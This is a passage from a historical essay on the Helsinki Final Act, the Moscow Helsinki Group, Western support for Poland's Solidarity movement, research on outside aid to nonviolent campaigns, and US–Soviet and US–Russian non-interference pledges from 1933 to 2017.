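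In March 1976 the newspaper columnists Rowland Evans and Robert Novak described the aim of the talk as an "organic union" between the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Sonnenfeldt had not spoken of a union. Długołęcki notes in *The Sonnenfeldt Doctrine* that speculation about the supposed doctrine embarrassed the government in Warsaw as well. In April, in a briefing preserved in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Eastern Europe* file, Sonnenfeldt told reporters that by "organic" he had meant a relationship that tolerated independence and national identity rather than one resting on force. When a reporter asked how this differed from a sphere of influence, he said that Washington had never accepted an exclusive sphere "from which all others are excluded", but that Soviet influence in the region was a fact.

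That answer rejected the word but kept much of the substance. In London Sonnenfeldt had called for restraint in the West, and in the briefing he said that "fostering uprisings" would not be responsible. This was abstention, but he was offering Moscow nothing and asking for nothing in return. As in 1956, an American official wanted to avoid a war that nobody could control, and he said so to colleagues from whom he had no reason to hide a bargain. He also told them that the Final Act "did not recognize Soviet hegemony" and that the Soviets were slowly finding this out.

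The Helsinki agreement did Ford lasting political damage. In a televised debate in October 1976, a journalist asked him whether it had in effect accepted Soviet dominance of Eastern Europe. Ford answered that there was "no Soviet domination of Eastern Europe", which was so plainly false that it hurt his campaign. He lost the election to Jimmy Carter.

### How citizens used the Act

The change began with a clause near the end of the Act that required each state to publish the text and "make it known as widely as possible". The Soviet press printed it in full, so Soviet citizens could read in their own newspapers that Brezhnev had promised them freedom of conscience.

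In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and ten others founded a group in Moscow to monitor how the government kept these promises. The founding declaration, which appears in the International Society for Human Rights' *Principles of the Moscow Helsinki Group are still relevant*, links humanitarian questions directly to international security and calls on people in the other signatory states to set up groups of their own. The members collected complaints and typed them up as numbered documents. Lyudmila Alexeyeva, one of the founders, recalled in The Moscow Times' *On This Day in 1976 the Moscow Helsinki Group Was Founded* (2025) that they then asked foreign journalists to send the information to newspapers and governments abroad.

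The group argued that a government that had made a promise to 34 others could not call breaking it a purely internal affair. It was not asking foreign states to overthrow anyone. Lawyers had accepted a similar argument about treaties since the 1920s, when the Permanent Court of International Justice held that international obligations could narrow what counted as domestic. The Act was not a treaty, so the group's argument from it was political, but the UN covenants were binding and the Soviet Union had ratified them.

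Czechoslovakia had also ratified the covenants, which came into force there in March 1976. In January 1977 about 240 Czechs and Slovaks issued Charter 77, which compared the rights in the covenants and the Final Act with conditions in their country. Among its first spokesmen were the playwright Václav Havel, the philosopher Jan Patočka, and Jiří Hájek, who had been foreign minister during the Prague Spring. They described the Charter as an open community with no political programme, and offered to hold a dialogue with the government. The authorities responded with interrogations, dismissals and a press campaign. Patočka died in March 1977 after long questioning by the police, and in 1979 a court sentenced Havel to four and a half years in prison.

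The U.S. Congress took up the subject over Kissinger's objections. Millicent Fenwick, a Republican who had met dissidents in the Soviet Union in 1975, proposed a commission to monitor compliance with the Act, and Ford signed it into law in June 1976. Members of Congress now had a staff that received the Moscow group's documents and held hearings on them, and a future secretary of state who preferred quiet would not control it. In 1978 private citizens in New York founded Helsinki Watch, which later became Human Rights Watch.

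### The Soviet answer

The KGB began watching the Moscow group as soon as it formed, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2006). Memoranda listed in the Bukovsky Archive's *How to halt Helsinki Groups* (1977) show that in November 1976 the KGB reported on the groups' "anti-Soviet goals", and in early January it proposed measures against the Moscow group and its offshoots in Ukraine and Lithuania. Later that month the party's Secretariat approved action against Orlov, Alexander Ginzburg, the Ukrainian writer Mykola Rudenko and the Lithuanian poet Tomas Venclova. Police arrested the first three in February. Venclova had just emigrated, and the government took away his citizenship.

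Carter, who took office that January, wrote a letter of support to the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Brezhnev replied to Carter that he would not allow interference in Soviet internal affairs under humanitarian slogans. In March police arrested another of the Moscow group's founders, Anatoly Shcharansky. The Bukovsky Archive's *The 1970s* lists a Politburo meeting of June 1978 at which Yuri Andropov, the KGB chief, briefed the leadership on Shcharansky's coming trial. The court sentenced him to thirteen years for treason and espionage. Orlov had already received seven years in a labour camp and five in exile.

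The Act had provided for a meeting in Belgrade to review how the states were keeping their promises. The meeting opened in October 1977, while Orlov, Ginzburg and Shcharansky were in custody. Arthur Goldberg, the American delegate, raised individual cases, which made some allies uncomfortable because they feared for détente. Soviet delegates cited Principle VI and complained in turn about unemployment and racial discrimination in the United States. This was reciprocity of a kind, but instead of both keeping silent, each side was now criticising the other's domestic affairs at a conference both had agreed to attend. The closing document of March 1978 did not mention human rights, but it committed the states to meet again, which kept the subject on the agenda.

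By the time the next review meeting opened in Madrid, in November 1980, Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and détente was over. *Killing the Spirit of Helsinki* (Blake, 1980), an article in *Time*, reported that arrests of dissidents had soared and that Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union had fallen from a monthly average of 4,275 in 1979 to 1,625. Some observers thought that Moscow had timed the crackdown to show its contempt for the meeting. The fall in emigration suggests that it depended more on Moscow's overall relations with Washington than on anything in the third basket.

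The Moscow group disbanded before the Madrid meeting ended. After August 1981 only three members remained at liberty: Elena Bonner, Sakharov's wife; the physicist Naum Meiman; and Sophia Kalistratova, a retired lawyer of 75. On 6 September 1982 the authorities charged Kalistratova. According to the group's last statement, which A Chronicle of Current Events' *MHG 195, Sept ’82 (65.20)* (2021) reproduces, the main evidence against her was the group's own documents, numbers 69 to 181. Western delegates had quoted these papers at the review meetings. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battered and bitter, Moscow's 'Helsinki group' decides to disband* counted 194 earlier statements. In number 195, less than a page long, the three announced that they were ending their work.

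NATO (1982) reported that only a few Soviet monitors were still free, and in February 1983 the British government told Parliament that the group had ended (Hansard, 1983). Western governments protested, but the Madrid meeting continued until September, with an interruption over the suppression of Solidarity, Poland's independent trade union. It closed with an agreement to hold further meetings on human rights in Ottawa and on human contacts in Bern, neither of which produced an agreed document.

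### Vienna and the end of the non-intervention defence

Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for twenty months when a third review meeting opened in Vienna in November 1986. His foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, surprised the delegates by proposing a human rights conference in Moscow. A month later Anatoly Marchenko, another founder of the Moscow group, died in prison after a hunger strike for the release of political prisoners. The next day, according to the dates in the Bukovsky Archive's *Sakharov, Andrei*, the party's Secretariat was dealing with the release of Sakharov and Bonner from internal exile. Gorbachev had decided to release them before Marchenko died.

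Western governments made the Moscow conference conditional on improvements in Soviet human rights. Over the next two years the Soviet government released most of its known political prisoners, allowed more people to emigrate, and stopped jamming Radio Liberty, the American station that broadcast to the Soviet Union. The Vienna meeting ended in January 1989 with an agreement that required each signatory to reply when another asked for information on a human rights case. A government that cited Principle VI to avoid discussing its prisoners would now be breaking this agreement.

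In September 1989 Hungary let thousands of East Germans cross its border into Austria, setting aside a 1969 treaty that required it to stop them. It cited its international human rights commitments, and East Germany accused Hungary of interfering in its internal affairs. Two Communist governments were now disputing the limits of Principles VI and VII. At the Moscow conference in the autumn of 1991, shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved that December, the participants declared that human rights commitments "do not belong exclusively to the internal affairs of the State concerned".

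### How much the Act achieved

The political scientist Daniel Thomas, whose book *The Helsinki Effect* gave the argument its name, holds that the Act's human rights norms helped to bring down Communist rule. He argues that Communist governments, by accepting the norms, gave their opponents a standard to hold them to, and that the resulting appeals weakened one-party rule at home and changed what Western governments asked for abroad. The historian Sarah Snyder emphasizes people more than norms. She argues that pressure from a network of dissidents, émigrés, journalists, members of Congress and diplomats persuaded Gorbachev and Shevardnadze that they could not have better relations with the West without changing their treatment of their own citizens. Her best evidence is the bargaining in Vienna, where the Soviet government wanted something and the West set conditions for agreeing to it.

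Sceptics answer that the same Act and much the same network had failed for years against Brezhnev and Andropov. By 1982 the members of the Soviet groups were in prison or exile, and Charter 77 never gathered more than about two thousand signatures. The difference by 1986 was Gorbachev, who had his own reasons for reform, including a failing economy and the cost of the arms race. Gottfried Niedhart, reviewing Michael Cotey Morgan's history of the Act in a roundtable reposted by the blog Diplomatizzando, found insufficient proof that the Act was crucial in undermining the Communist regimes, or that it influenced Gorbachev when he accepted a united Germany in NATO. Albania is also a problem for Thomas's argument, because its rulers never signed in 1975 yet fell within two years of the others, though by then they had the others' example in front of them.

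The sceptics are convincing on the timing. The Act could not free prisoners while the Soviet leadership wanted to hold them, and the monitors lost years of their lives because of their reports. The sceptics are weaker on what Gorbachev did once he had decided to improve relations. Western delegates came to Vienna with the names of prisoners and of families whom the authorities had refused permission to leave, and they had many of those names because people like Orlov and Kalistratova had recorded them. The Act's influence on Hungary's decision to open its border in 1989 is less clear. The promise of West German credits also mattered, and a government that wanted the money would also have wanted a respectable reason for opening the border.

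Fried, who thinks the Act mattered, claims only that it "may have encouraged and accelerated" trends that it did not cause. That seems about right for Eastern Europe as a whole. The Act had a more definite effect on Western governments. After 1956 Washington had given up its main platform for protest over Hungary in return for an amnesty. After 1975 it had a recurring conference, and if it said nothing there about prisoners, it had to explain its silence to Congress, to émigrés and to the prisoners' friends. None of this was a promise of help, and the three people who signed statement number 195 received none that could keep their group going.

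## Poland in the 1980s and the effect of outside support

By September 1982, when the last free members of the Moscow Helsinki Group gave up their work, people in Western Europe and the United States were smuggling printing ink, radios and cash to the Polish opposition. Poland was as firmly in the Soviet sphere as Hungary and Czechoslovakia, and its workers had rebelled in 1956, 1970 and 1976 with little Western help. Their next rebellion drew foreign support for most of a decade, so it is a good case for judging what such support can do.

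### An American union defies its government

Strikes began in July 1980 and spread to the Gdańsk shipyard in August. On 20 August Lane Kirkland, president of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation that had given Solzhenitsyn his platform in 1975, promised the strikers full support and criticised the Carter administration for its silence. He then urged foreign unions to join American dockworkers' boycott of Polish ships. On 31 August the Polish government accepted the workers' right to form independent unions. The resulting union, Solidarity, had ten million members within a month, according to Eric Chenoweth's *AFL-CIO Support for Solidarity* (2016).

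Carter and his secretary of state, Edmund Muskie, asked Kirkland not to set up an aid fund for the Poles because they feared it would provoke Moscow or Warsaw. Kirkland set it up anyway in early September and told reporters that government policy was a matter for governments. Washington was practising non-interference, but a union was a third party, not bound by any understanding between the superpowers.

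According to the historian Gregory Domber's *What Putin Misunderstands about American Power* (2014), Solidarity also kept its distance from foreign governments and accepted only such things as fax machines, office supplies and printing equipment, and only from other unions. His conference paper *Émigré Networks, the National Endowment for Democracy, and American Support to Solidarność* (2009) reports that the fund had raised nearly $250,000 by November 1981, mostly in gifts of less than $20.

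Kirkland also wanted Washington to announce in advance how it would punish a crackdown, including with a trade embargo on the whole Soviet bloc. When Soviet troops massed near Poland in December 1980 and April 1981, Carter and then his successor, Ronald Reagan, warned Moscow against an invasion. Neither gave a similar warning about a crackdown by the Polish government itself. Eric Chenoweth says that an informant in the Polish high command had given the Americans the plans for a crackdown, and that they neither tried to deter it nor warned Solidarity.

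### Martial law and the sanctions

On the night of 12 December 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, the Polish party leader, imposed martial law, as Leonid Brezhnev had been pressing him to do. The authorities interned thousands of Solidarity activists and drove the rest underground. According to Eric Chenoweth, the State Department first called on both sides to refrain from violence, and some officials were relieved that Polish rather than Soviet troops had carried out the crackdown.

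Reagan wrote to Brezhnev asking him to permit a restoration of human rights in Poland. Kirkland complained that no American president had ever before "accepted the premise of Soviet control over Eastern Europe". This overstated the contrast with earlier presidents, since Eisenhower and Nixon had both acknowledged Soviet security interests there. But Kirkland was right about Reagan's wording, because asking Brezhnev to permit the change accepted that the decision was Moscow's.

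Reagan sounded much fiercer in private. The Polish political scientist Tomasz Kozłowski, reviewing Seth Jones's book on the CIA's Polish operation, quotes him telling the National Security Council that he wanted "a total quarantine on the USSR. Not detente!" The sanctions fell well short of a quarantine. On 23 December the United States cancelled a 100-million-dollar farm credit to Poland, suspended talks on its debts, and withdrew Polish landing and fishing rights. Six days later it imposed limited trade sanctions on the Soviet Union. In October 1982, after the Polish parliament formally abolished Solidarity, Reagan also withdrew the low tariffs Poland had as a favoured trading partner.

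Kirkland thought the strongest weapon was Poland's foreign debt, then more than 25 billion dollars and already in default. Reagan refused to call it in. Instead, in January 1982, his government paid American banks 71 million dollars to cover loans Poland had not repaid. Reagan told Kirkland that the weakness of the NATO alliance limited what he could do.

The United States said it would lift the sanctions once the Polish government released political prisoners, legalised Solidarity and resumed a dialogue with Polish society. Every year the State Department argued for easing them and the AFL-CIO argued against it. Lech Wałęsa, Solidarity's leader, supported the sanctions until 1986. Eric Chenoweth credits the unions with keeping some of them in place until Solidarity was legal again, but the most important ones ended earlier. Reagan lifted the remaining trade and credit restrictions in February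 1987, after an amnesty for political prisoners but two years before Solidarity regained its legal status.

### What the support cost

Solidarity's underground leaders opened a Coordinating Office in Brussels in July 1982 to represent the union abroad. European unions paid for it at first, and French contributions alone came to about $1 million. Large American sums arrived only after Congress began to finance the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), a private foundation that started work in 1984. The AFL-CIO's international arm passed about $300,000 a year of NED money to the Brussels office. That was two-thirds of the office's budget, according to LAWCHA's *Solidarity to Shock Therapy* (2022).

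The CIA ran a separate programme, codenamed QRHELPFUL, which Reagan approved on 4 November 1982, according to the New York Journal of Books review of Jones's book *A Covert Action*. Kozłowski reports that in 1983 the agency spent $600,000 on communications equipment, $300,000 on printing material, $100,000 on prisoners' families, and most of the rest of its $2 million on propaganda and on Solidarity members living abroad.

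| Source of American money | Years | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts to the AFL-CIO's aid fund | 1980–82 | about $500,000 | Eric Chenoweth |
| Congress, through NED | 1984–89 | just under $10 million | Domber |
| CIA | 1983–91 | about $20 million | Kozłowski |

Eric Chenoweth also estimates that the AFL-CIO distributed four million dollars in aid, but much of that must be NED money already counted in the table. The three amounts add up to about 30 million dollars, less than one dollar per person in Poland. Domber notes that a single MX nuclear missile cost 70 million dollars to develop and produce.

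The table also shows how little private bodies could do alone, since gifts from union members made up less than two per cent of the total. If Washington had promised Moscow to stop helping the Polish opposition and kept its word, American unions could still have sent small sums and European unions rather more. Leaving CIA money aside, Domber estimates that between half and two-thirds of the money that reached the opposition was American, though he lacked complete European records.

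### Émigrés, couriers and the Church

The people who got the money into Poland were nearly all Poles. Mirosław Chojecki, a former underground publisher who was abroad when martial law was declared, took printing presses apart and hid the pieces on lorries carrying relief supplies. Irena Lasota, who had left Poland in 1970, emptied containers of chocolate syrup, filled them with printing ink and posted them to friends in food parcels. The authorities distrusted Andrzej Paczkowski, an academic, but he could still travel as a courier because he was president of the Polish mountaineering association and the sports ministry held his passport.

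Couriers usually carried about 500 dollars each, so that one arrest would not cost much. Underground newspapers confirmed the larger deliveries by printing code words among their thank-you notes to donors. The Brussels office preferred big shipments, which went wrong more often. After the authorities seized one convoy of three lorries, they laid out its contents in a Warsaw football stadium for the television cameras.

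Some of the smuggling routes into Poland were older than Solidarity. From the late 1950s the CIA secretly paid bookshops and émigré institutions in London, Paris and other cities to give banned books to Polish travellers, who took home more than 41,000 in 1969. According to a book review in the CIA's own journal (CIA, 2025), the agency later used some of the same smuggling methods to supply the underground with equipment.

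The Catholic Church gave the opposition much of its symbolism and, in John Paul II, a Polish pope. It also sheltered lectures on its premises on subjects that the state censored. NED paid 90,000 dollars a year for food, clothes and medicine for political prisoners and their families, which the Polish bishops' charitable commission distributed. Activists hid cash in some of these shipments to cover fines and lost wages. According to the grant application, this was "not a charitable project but based purely on political considerations". Mixing politics with relief could have given the government grounds to stop the convoys.

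### Why the West supported people here

In 1956 Washington considered sending arms to Hungary but decided against it. The Polish opposition asked for ink and paper, which were cheap and gave Moscow a much weaker reason to escalate than arms would have. Kozłowski contrasts the Polish operation with American support for the Afghan guerrillas fighting the Soviet army in the same years. He puts that support at five billion dollars, mostly military aid.

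The non-interference clause of the Helsinki Final Act left some room for helping a nonviolent movement, although Warsaw could still call funding for it indirect intervention.

The CIA sent its money through so many intermediaries that, according to Kirkus Reviews, the Poles did not know where it came from. John Davis, the senior American diplomat in Warsaw, forbade the agency's officers at the embassy to meet Solidarity's leaders because he feared the government would expose the leaders as foreign agents. The secrecy protected them, but it also meant that some people bore the risk of working with CIA money without having agreed to it. In 1994 Zbigniew Bujak, a former underground leader, angrily denied that he had taken money from the CIA but confirmed that he had accepted it from unions and Western charities.

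Despite the disguise, the Soviet and Polish security services were convinced that the CIA was financing the opposition. Mieczysław Rakowski, the deputy prime minister, remarked in 1985 that it would be strange if foreign intelligence were not active in Poland. Deniability still spared both governments a public confrontation, much as silence about a tacit understanding had.

Washington also had less to lose because détente was over and Moscow had little cooperation left to withdraw in retaliation. The two-power model would therefore predict less American restraint.

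### How much it mattered

The dispute over American support is mostly about whether it caused the fall of Communist rule in Poland. Strikes in the spring and summer of 1988 frightened Jaruzelski's government into negotiating. The Round Table talks of early 1989 restored Solidarity's legal status and allowed partly free elections in June, in which the opposition won all but one of the seats open to it. On 24 August Tadeusz Mazowiecki became the first non-Communist to lead a government in Eastern Europe since the Second World War. The old ruling parties kept half of his cabinet, according to *Evaluating International Influences on Democratic Development*, a study of the Polish transition. Jaruzelski became president.

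Domber concludes that the United States "did not topple the communist system in Poland". He attributes the outcome to a failing economy, a despised government and an opposition that most Poles believed in. The Wilson Center's *Empowering Revolution*, a seminar summary of his argument, adds that Soviet reforms made room for change. Kozłowski quotes Jones himself as saying that neither the CIA nor the White House expected its help to overthrow Jaruzelski. They hoped to keep the opposition organised, help it reach the public, and press the regime to ease its repression.

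But Domber also argues that the money mattered. By 1986 the government felt secure enough to free its remaining political prisoners, and underground writers were calling Solidarity a dead movement. When younger workers went on strike two years later, the government needed somebody with enough authority to calm them, and Solidarity was the only candidate. Domber doubts that it would have been strong enough to play this role without Western support. Konstanty Gebert, an underground publisher, told him the same: "Money. We could not have done it on our own."

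Eric Chenoweth makes the strongest claim, that the AFL-CIO's campaign was essential to Solidarity's survival and eventual victory. He ran a committee that took part in the campaign and received union money, and he admits his view is "not unbiased". Wałęsa and others have said much the same about Solidarity's survival, although people thanking their benefactors tend to overstate the help they received. *Surviving the Underground*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, says more modestly that Solidarity survived "thanks, in part" to American labour.

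There is a much better case that Western money kept Solidarity going through the lean years of 1984 to 1988 than that it was necessary for Solidarity's victory. The opposition in Czechoslovakia received far less Western money, yet Communist rule there collapsed within months of Mazowiecki's appointment. The Czechoslovak opposition had the Polish example to follow, but the comparison suggests that foreign money was not necessary to bring down a Communist regime once Moscow had stopped defending it.

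Foreign money also affected who led the opposition. More than 60 per cent of NED's Polish funds went through Solidarity's channels, so its leaders had a large say in who else received any. More radical groups, such as Fighting Solidarity and the Confederation for an Independent Poland, received less. In 1989 Washington used its influence to slow events down. Davis explained to Solidarity's members of parliament how to arrange absences so that fewer of them would need to vote for Jaruzelski as president, and President George H. W. Bush publicly supported the general during a visit in July. Bush's diplomats were still about as cautious as the American planners of 1964 had been.

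### What the statistics show

One country cannot show how much outside support matters in general. *The Role of External Support in Nonviolent Campaigns* (Erica Chenoweth and Stephan, 2021) is the largest attempt to measure this for unarmed movements. (Erica Chenoweth and Eric Chenoweth are different authors.) Chenoweth and Stephan compiled 25,265 publicly reported incidents of support, covering all 67 campaigns between 2000 and 2013 in which unarmed people tried to remove a government or gain independence. They added the South African struggle against apartheid and five countries without such a campaign. They classified each incident by type, giver, recipient and timing, and looked for correlations between support and campaign size, deaths, defections from the security forces, and success. They also interviewed more than 80 people about eight of the campaigns, including those in Serbia,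 Egypt and Syria.

Their main conclusion is that outside support always comes second to what local people do, and that there is little evidence that it is either necessary or sufficient for success. The results differ greatly by type:

| Type of support | What went with it |
|---|---|
| Training before the campaign's peak | More participants, fewer deaths, more defections |
| Money given directly to a movement | Fewer participants; no other significant effect |
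| Support for armed groups at the same time | Fewer participants, less discipline, fewer defections, less success |
| Long-term aid to unions, media and civic groups | Generally helpful, mostly indirectly |
| Diplomatic pressure against repression | Helpful, according to the interviews |
| Sanctions | Mixed, because they can also block aid to activists |

The finding on training is the most encouraging, but it rests on only 109 incidents, less than half of one per cent of the total. About 82 per cent of incidents were financial, and in two-thirds of all incidents the recipient was a government, because the researchers drew heavily on a database of official aid. They counted such aid if its purpose was to support civil society, but a Finnish grant to improve democratic participation in Mexico has little in common with smuggling cash to a printer in hiding. Half of the transfers between governments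 came in the two years after a campaign had ended, too late to affect whether it succeeded.

The data also exclude secret aid, such as QRHELPFUL. The finding that direct funding goes with lower participation may therefore have little bearing on Poland, where ten million people had joined Solidarity before much foreign money arrived. The interviews are more useful here. Activists valued small grants that local leaders could spend as they chose, and complained of donors who imposed their own agendas. The Polish system of trusting couriers and accepting coded receipts happened to be close to what these activists asked for.

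Earlier statistical work was more pessimistic. It linked foreign state aid to fewer defections and a greater risk of massacre, perhaps because such aid makes a regime's claim that protesters are foreign agents more believable. But it used a very crude measure, recording only whether a campaign had received direct money from a foreign state. The evidence has not improved much since. In *External Support for Nonviolent Action*, a United States Institute of Peace review of thirty years of research, Jackson, Pinckney and Rivers found the literature on outside support "rife with gaps". Many studies examined a single case or drew conclusions that their evidence barely supported. They advised donors to do no harm and to defer to local activists, who bear almost all the risks.

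### Outsiders choose whom to help

Correlations between outside support and a movement's success are hard to interpret because outsiders do not choose movements at random. Suppose that 50 strong movements each have a 70 per cent chance of success and 50 weak ones a 30 per cent chance, and that outside support has no effect. If donors help 40 of the strong movements and ten of the weak ones, 31 of the 50 they help will succeed on average, or 62 per cent. Of the 50 they do not help, 19 will succeed on average, or 38 per cent. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly attribute the difference of 24 percentage points to outside support.

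The bias can also make outside support look useless or harmful even when it does some good, if outsiders mostly help movements that are in trouble. Foreign powers may also avoid movements inside a strong rival's sphere, which face the harshest opponents.

Chenoweth and Stephan acknowledge the problem but treat the donors' interests as a political reality, not as a threat to their conclusions. That is reasonable for advising activists, who have to deal with donors as they are, but it does not remove the bias. Randomised trials would remove it, but it would be unethical to assign protection from the police at random. The United States Institute of Peace was running such trials only for training courses, in Tunisia, Nicaragua and Sudan.

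Poland has the same problem. Solidarity attracted help because it was already the largest independent movement in the Soviet bloc, and Kirkland argued that it was worth backing because so large a movement would be hard to destroy. Solidarity's later success therefore cannot show what the same 30 million dollars would have achieved for the Moscow Helsinki Group.

### Whether the hope of rescue causes doomed risings

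The expectation of outside support may also do harm, even before anyone provides it. Economists call it moral hazard when insurance makes people take greater risks. In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), the political scientist Alan Kuperman applied the idea to Bosnia and Kosovo, arguing that leaders of weak groups rebelled because they expected foreign powers to rescue them if the state struck back brutally, and that their civilians died before the rescue came. On this view, a reputation for intervening can cause some of the massacres that intervention is supposed to stop.

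Kuperman's problem differs from the false hope that some Hungarians had in 1956, as an example shows. Suppose a group's leaders value victory at 10, a crushed rising at −5 and staying quiet at 0. They would win one time in ten alone and six times in ten with foreign help, so a rising is worth −3.5 to them on average without help and 4 with it. They will rebel if they think the chance of help is above about 47 per cent. If the real chance is only 20 per cent, the rising is worth −2, and an honest statement from abroad could have prevented their mistake.

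If help is certain, but the villagers who will suffer the reprisals value victory at only 3, the rising is still worth 4 to the leaders but −0.2 to the villagers. Honesty would not solve this, because nobody is mistaken. The promise of help makes it attractive for the leaders to risk other people's lives.

Critics have replied that threatened groups often fight because staying quiet is no safer, which in the example means that the value of doing nothing is well below 0. If so, foreign help seems less likely to have caused the rising. Alex Bellamy and Paul Williams argued in 2012 that rebellions and mass killings had not become more common after the United Nations endorsed a responsibility to protect populations in 2005, although Kuperman's theory predicts that they would. Their evidence counts against a large general effect but cannot rule out an effect in particular cases. It is also hard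 to establish afterwards what leaders expected, since few will admit that they risked a massacre.

The argument applies mainly to military rescue. It is a weak objection to the support that Solidarity received, because nobody could mistake that support for a promise of troops.

### What people lose when support stops

If outside support seldom decides whether a movement wins, withholding it should seldom decide the outcome either. A non-interference agreement that ended foreign grants and training would probably have weakened most of the campaigns in the 2000–2013 data somewhat and caused a few of the successful ones to fail. Nobody can reliably estimate the size of either effect.

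The loss could be larger under a bargain between great powers, for two reasons. Chenoweth and Stephan chose the years 2000 to 2013 partly because the United States then had no equal, so their data include no period in which two rivals kept out of each other's spheres. They also found that repressive governments often benefit from powerful allies, as Syria's did from Russia and Iran, and that an ally's refusal to back a regime can be decisive. Such refusals are rare, occurring in only 96 of the 25,265 incidents. A spheres-of-influence bargain would end foreign support for dissidents while leaving the dominant power free to arm the police.

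Measures of success or failure leave out much of what outside support provides. In the late 1980s a Polish cultural foundation used NED money to award $500 prizes to writers, publishers and human rights activists whom the authorities had fined or harassed. According to the grant report, a family of five in Poland could live on that amount for about six months.

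## Written pledges and promised silence from 1933 to 2026

In 1933 the United States promised Moscow in writing to stay out of Soviet internal affairs. The promise did not cover Poland, which was then independent, and where American government money later helped keep Solidarity going. Russian diplomats were still trying to revive the promise in 2020.

### The letters of 1933

The United States had refused to recognise the Soviet government since the revolution of 1917. President Franklin Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet foreign minister, ended that refusal on 16 November 1933 by exchanging letters in Washington. The letters survive in full as *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov* (1933).

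Litvinov made four pledges. His government would let the United States run its own affairs without interference. It would refrain from any act, "overt or covert", liable to injure the country's tranquillity, prosperity, order or security, and would restrain its officials and every organisation that it controlled or paid. It would not shelter groups that claimed to be the American government or attacked American territory, and it would not support armed groups against the United States. It would also not permit on its soil any organisation that aimed to overthrow the American political or social order.

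Roosevelt repeated Litvinov's pledges and promised to "adhere reciprocally" to them, but only as the policy of the Executive and "within the limits of the powers conferred by the Constitution and the laws". The Soviet pledge covered every organisation on Soviet territory, while the American one covered only the president and the officials under him. Roosevelt could not make promises for Congress, the newspapers or the unions.

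In return, Moscow got the diplomatic recognition it had wanted for years. In another letter from the same deal, Litvinov signed over to Washington the sums that Americans owed his government, pending a general settlement of debts.

Each side promised only not to interfere in the other's own jurisdiction, so neither was recognising a sphere of influence. But the Soviet pledge also covered American "territories or possessions", which in 1933 included the Philippines and Puerto Rico. Litvinov was therefore promising not to help people who resisted American rule there.

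Soviet citizens hardly appear in the letters. Roosevelt asked for freedom of worship and prompt notice of arrests, but only for Americans living in the Soviet Union. Litvinov answered with extracts from Soviet decrees, one of which allowed everyone to profess any religion or none. Neither man mentioned the Soviet government's persecution of its own believers or the famine that had just killed millions, many of them in Ukraine. Washington had said little about the famine even before it had relations with Moscow to protect, so the pledge does not explain this silence.

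### The Comintern congress of 1935

The dispute that followed was about the Comintern, which was based in Moscow and worked openly for revolution abroad. *Die Proteste der Vereinigten Staaten und anderer Mächte bei der Sowjetregierung* (1935), a German legal study of the affair, shows that Moscow had been denying responsibility for the Comintern since 1921, when Britain complained that speeches at a Comintern congress broke a ban on hostile propaganda in the two countries' new trade agreement. Litvinov replied that having Soviet ministers on its executive did not make the Comintern part of the state, just as having a Belgian and a British minister on the executive of the Second International, a rival socialist body, did not make that body part of their governments. The British answered that the Soviet ministers in question were Lenin and Trotsky.

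The American text of 1933 was broader than the British one. It covered organisations under the "direct or indirect control" of the Soviet government, and it banned subversive groups from Soviet soil whoever controlled them. Washington also interpreted it strictly. In July 1935, before the Comintern's seventh congress opened, Secretary of State Cordell Hull reminded William Bullitt, his ambassador in Moscow, that three acts would break the pledge: discussing the American Communist Party's activities at a Comintern meeting, passing resolutions about activities in the United States, and letting American Communists take part (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt)*). On Hull's reading, a conference speech could therefore be interference even if no money or weapons were involved.

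American Communists spoke at the congress about the growing strike movement at home. On 25 August Bullitt took a protest to Nikolai Krestinsky, the deputy foreign minister. Bullitt (1935) reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State* that Krestinsky said, "I can tell you before reading it that it will be rejected," but that he would read it anyway. In the note, Washington threatened "the most serious consequences" if Moscow did not prevent further breaches. Two days later the Soviet government replied that it had never accepted any obligations regarding the Comintern, and that Washington knew this. The Soviet ambassador, Alexander Troyanovsky, had meanwhile complained to the press about a campaign in America against his government. In his statement, quoted in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt)*,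 he cited the biblical verse about the mote in a brother's eye.

Hull had the better argument about the text of Litvinov's pledge. Litvinov had promised not to permit "any organization" with revolutionary aims against the United States, and the Comintern was the best-known one in the world. Hull also said Moscow could not claim to be unable to stop it, because its power over organisations within its territory was "absolute". He made this case in a press statement rather than a second formal note because Washington did not want to make relations worse. Britain, Italy, Latvia and Japan also protested. Moscow answered the Japanese by complaining that Japan supported anti-Soviet Russian exiles in Manchuria.

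The United States never followed through on its warning of serious consequences. It had already recognized the Soviet government in exchange for the pledge, withdrawing recognition would have been awkward, and it had no smaller penalty ready. Stalin dissolved the Comintern only in 1943, when he wanted the goodwill of his wartime allies.

### Russia offers to renew the pledge

By 2017 Moscow was the side asking for a pledge of non-interference. In January of that year, American intelligence agencies had concluded that the Kremlin directed interference in the 2016 presidential election, which Moscow denied. On 17 July Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, met Thomas Shannon, the third-ranking official at the State Department, and proposed a mutual ban on political interference. BuzzFeed News revealed the offer in December, citing three senior American officials who said the administration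 had rejected it.

The Trump administration turned down the pact partly because of timing. A special counsel, Robert Mueller, was investigating Russian interference, and politicians of both parties had just mocked President Donald Trump for proposing a joint cyber unit with Vladimir Putin. Intelligence officers also warned that it would be hard to make sure Russia complied, according to Metro US's *Trump administration turned down major anti-meddling pact with Russia*. The most important reason was that the United States was unwilling to accept the same limits on its own activities. "We would have to give up democracy promotion in Russia," a senior State Department official said.

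An essay in The American Interest, by a member of Hillary Clinton's delegation to a 2011 conference in Vilnius, explains what Moscow wanted to stop. Two days after Russia's fraud-ridden parliamentary elections, Clinton, then secretary of state, said in Vilnius that Russians deserved to have their votes counted. Large protests followed, and Putin later claimed that her statement had "sent a signal" to American agents. In 2012 Russia expelled USAID, the American aid agency, partly over its support for GOLOS, a network of Russian election monitors. Ryabkov's offer does not prove that Russia interfered in 2016, though the essay treats it as confirmation. A government can offer to renounce something it denies doing, and the Russian Foreign Ministry said it was only restating the principle of 1933.

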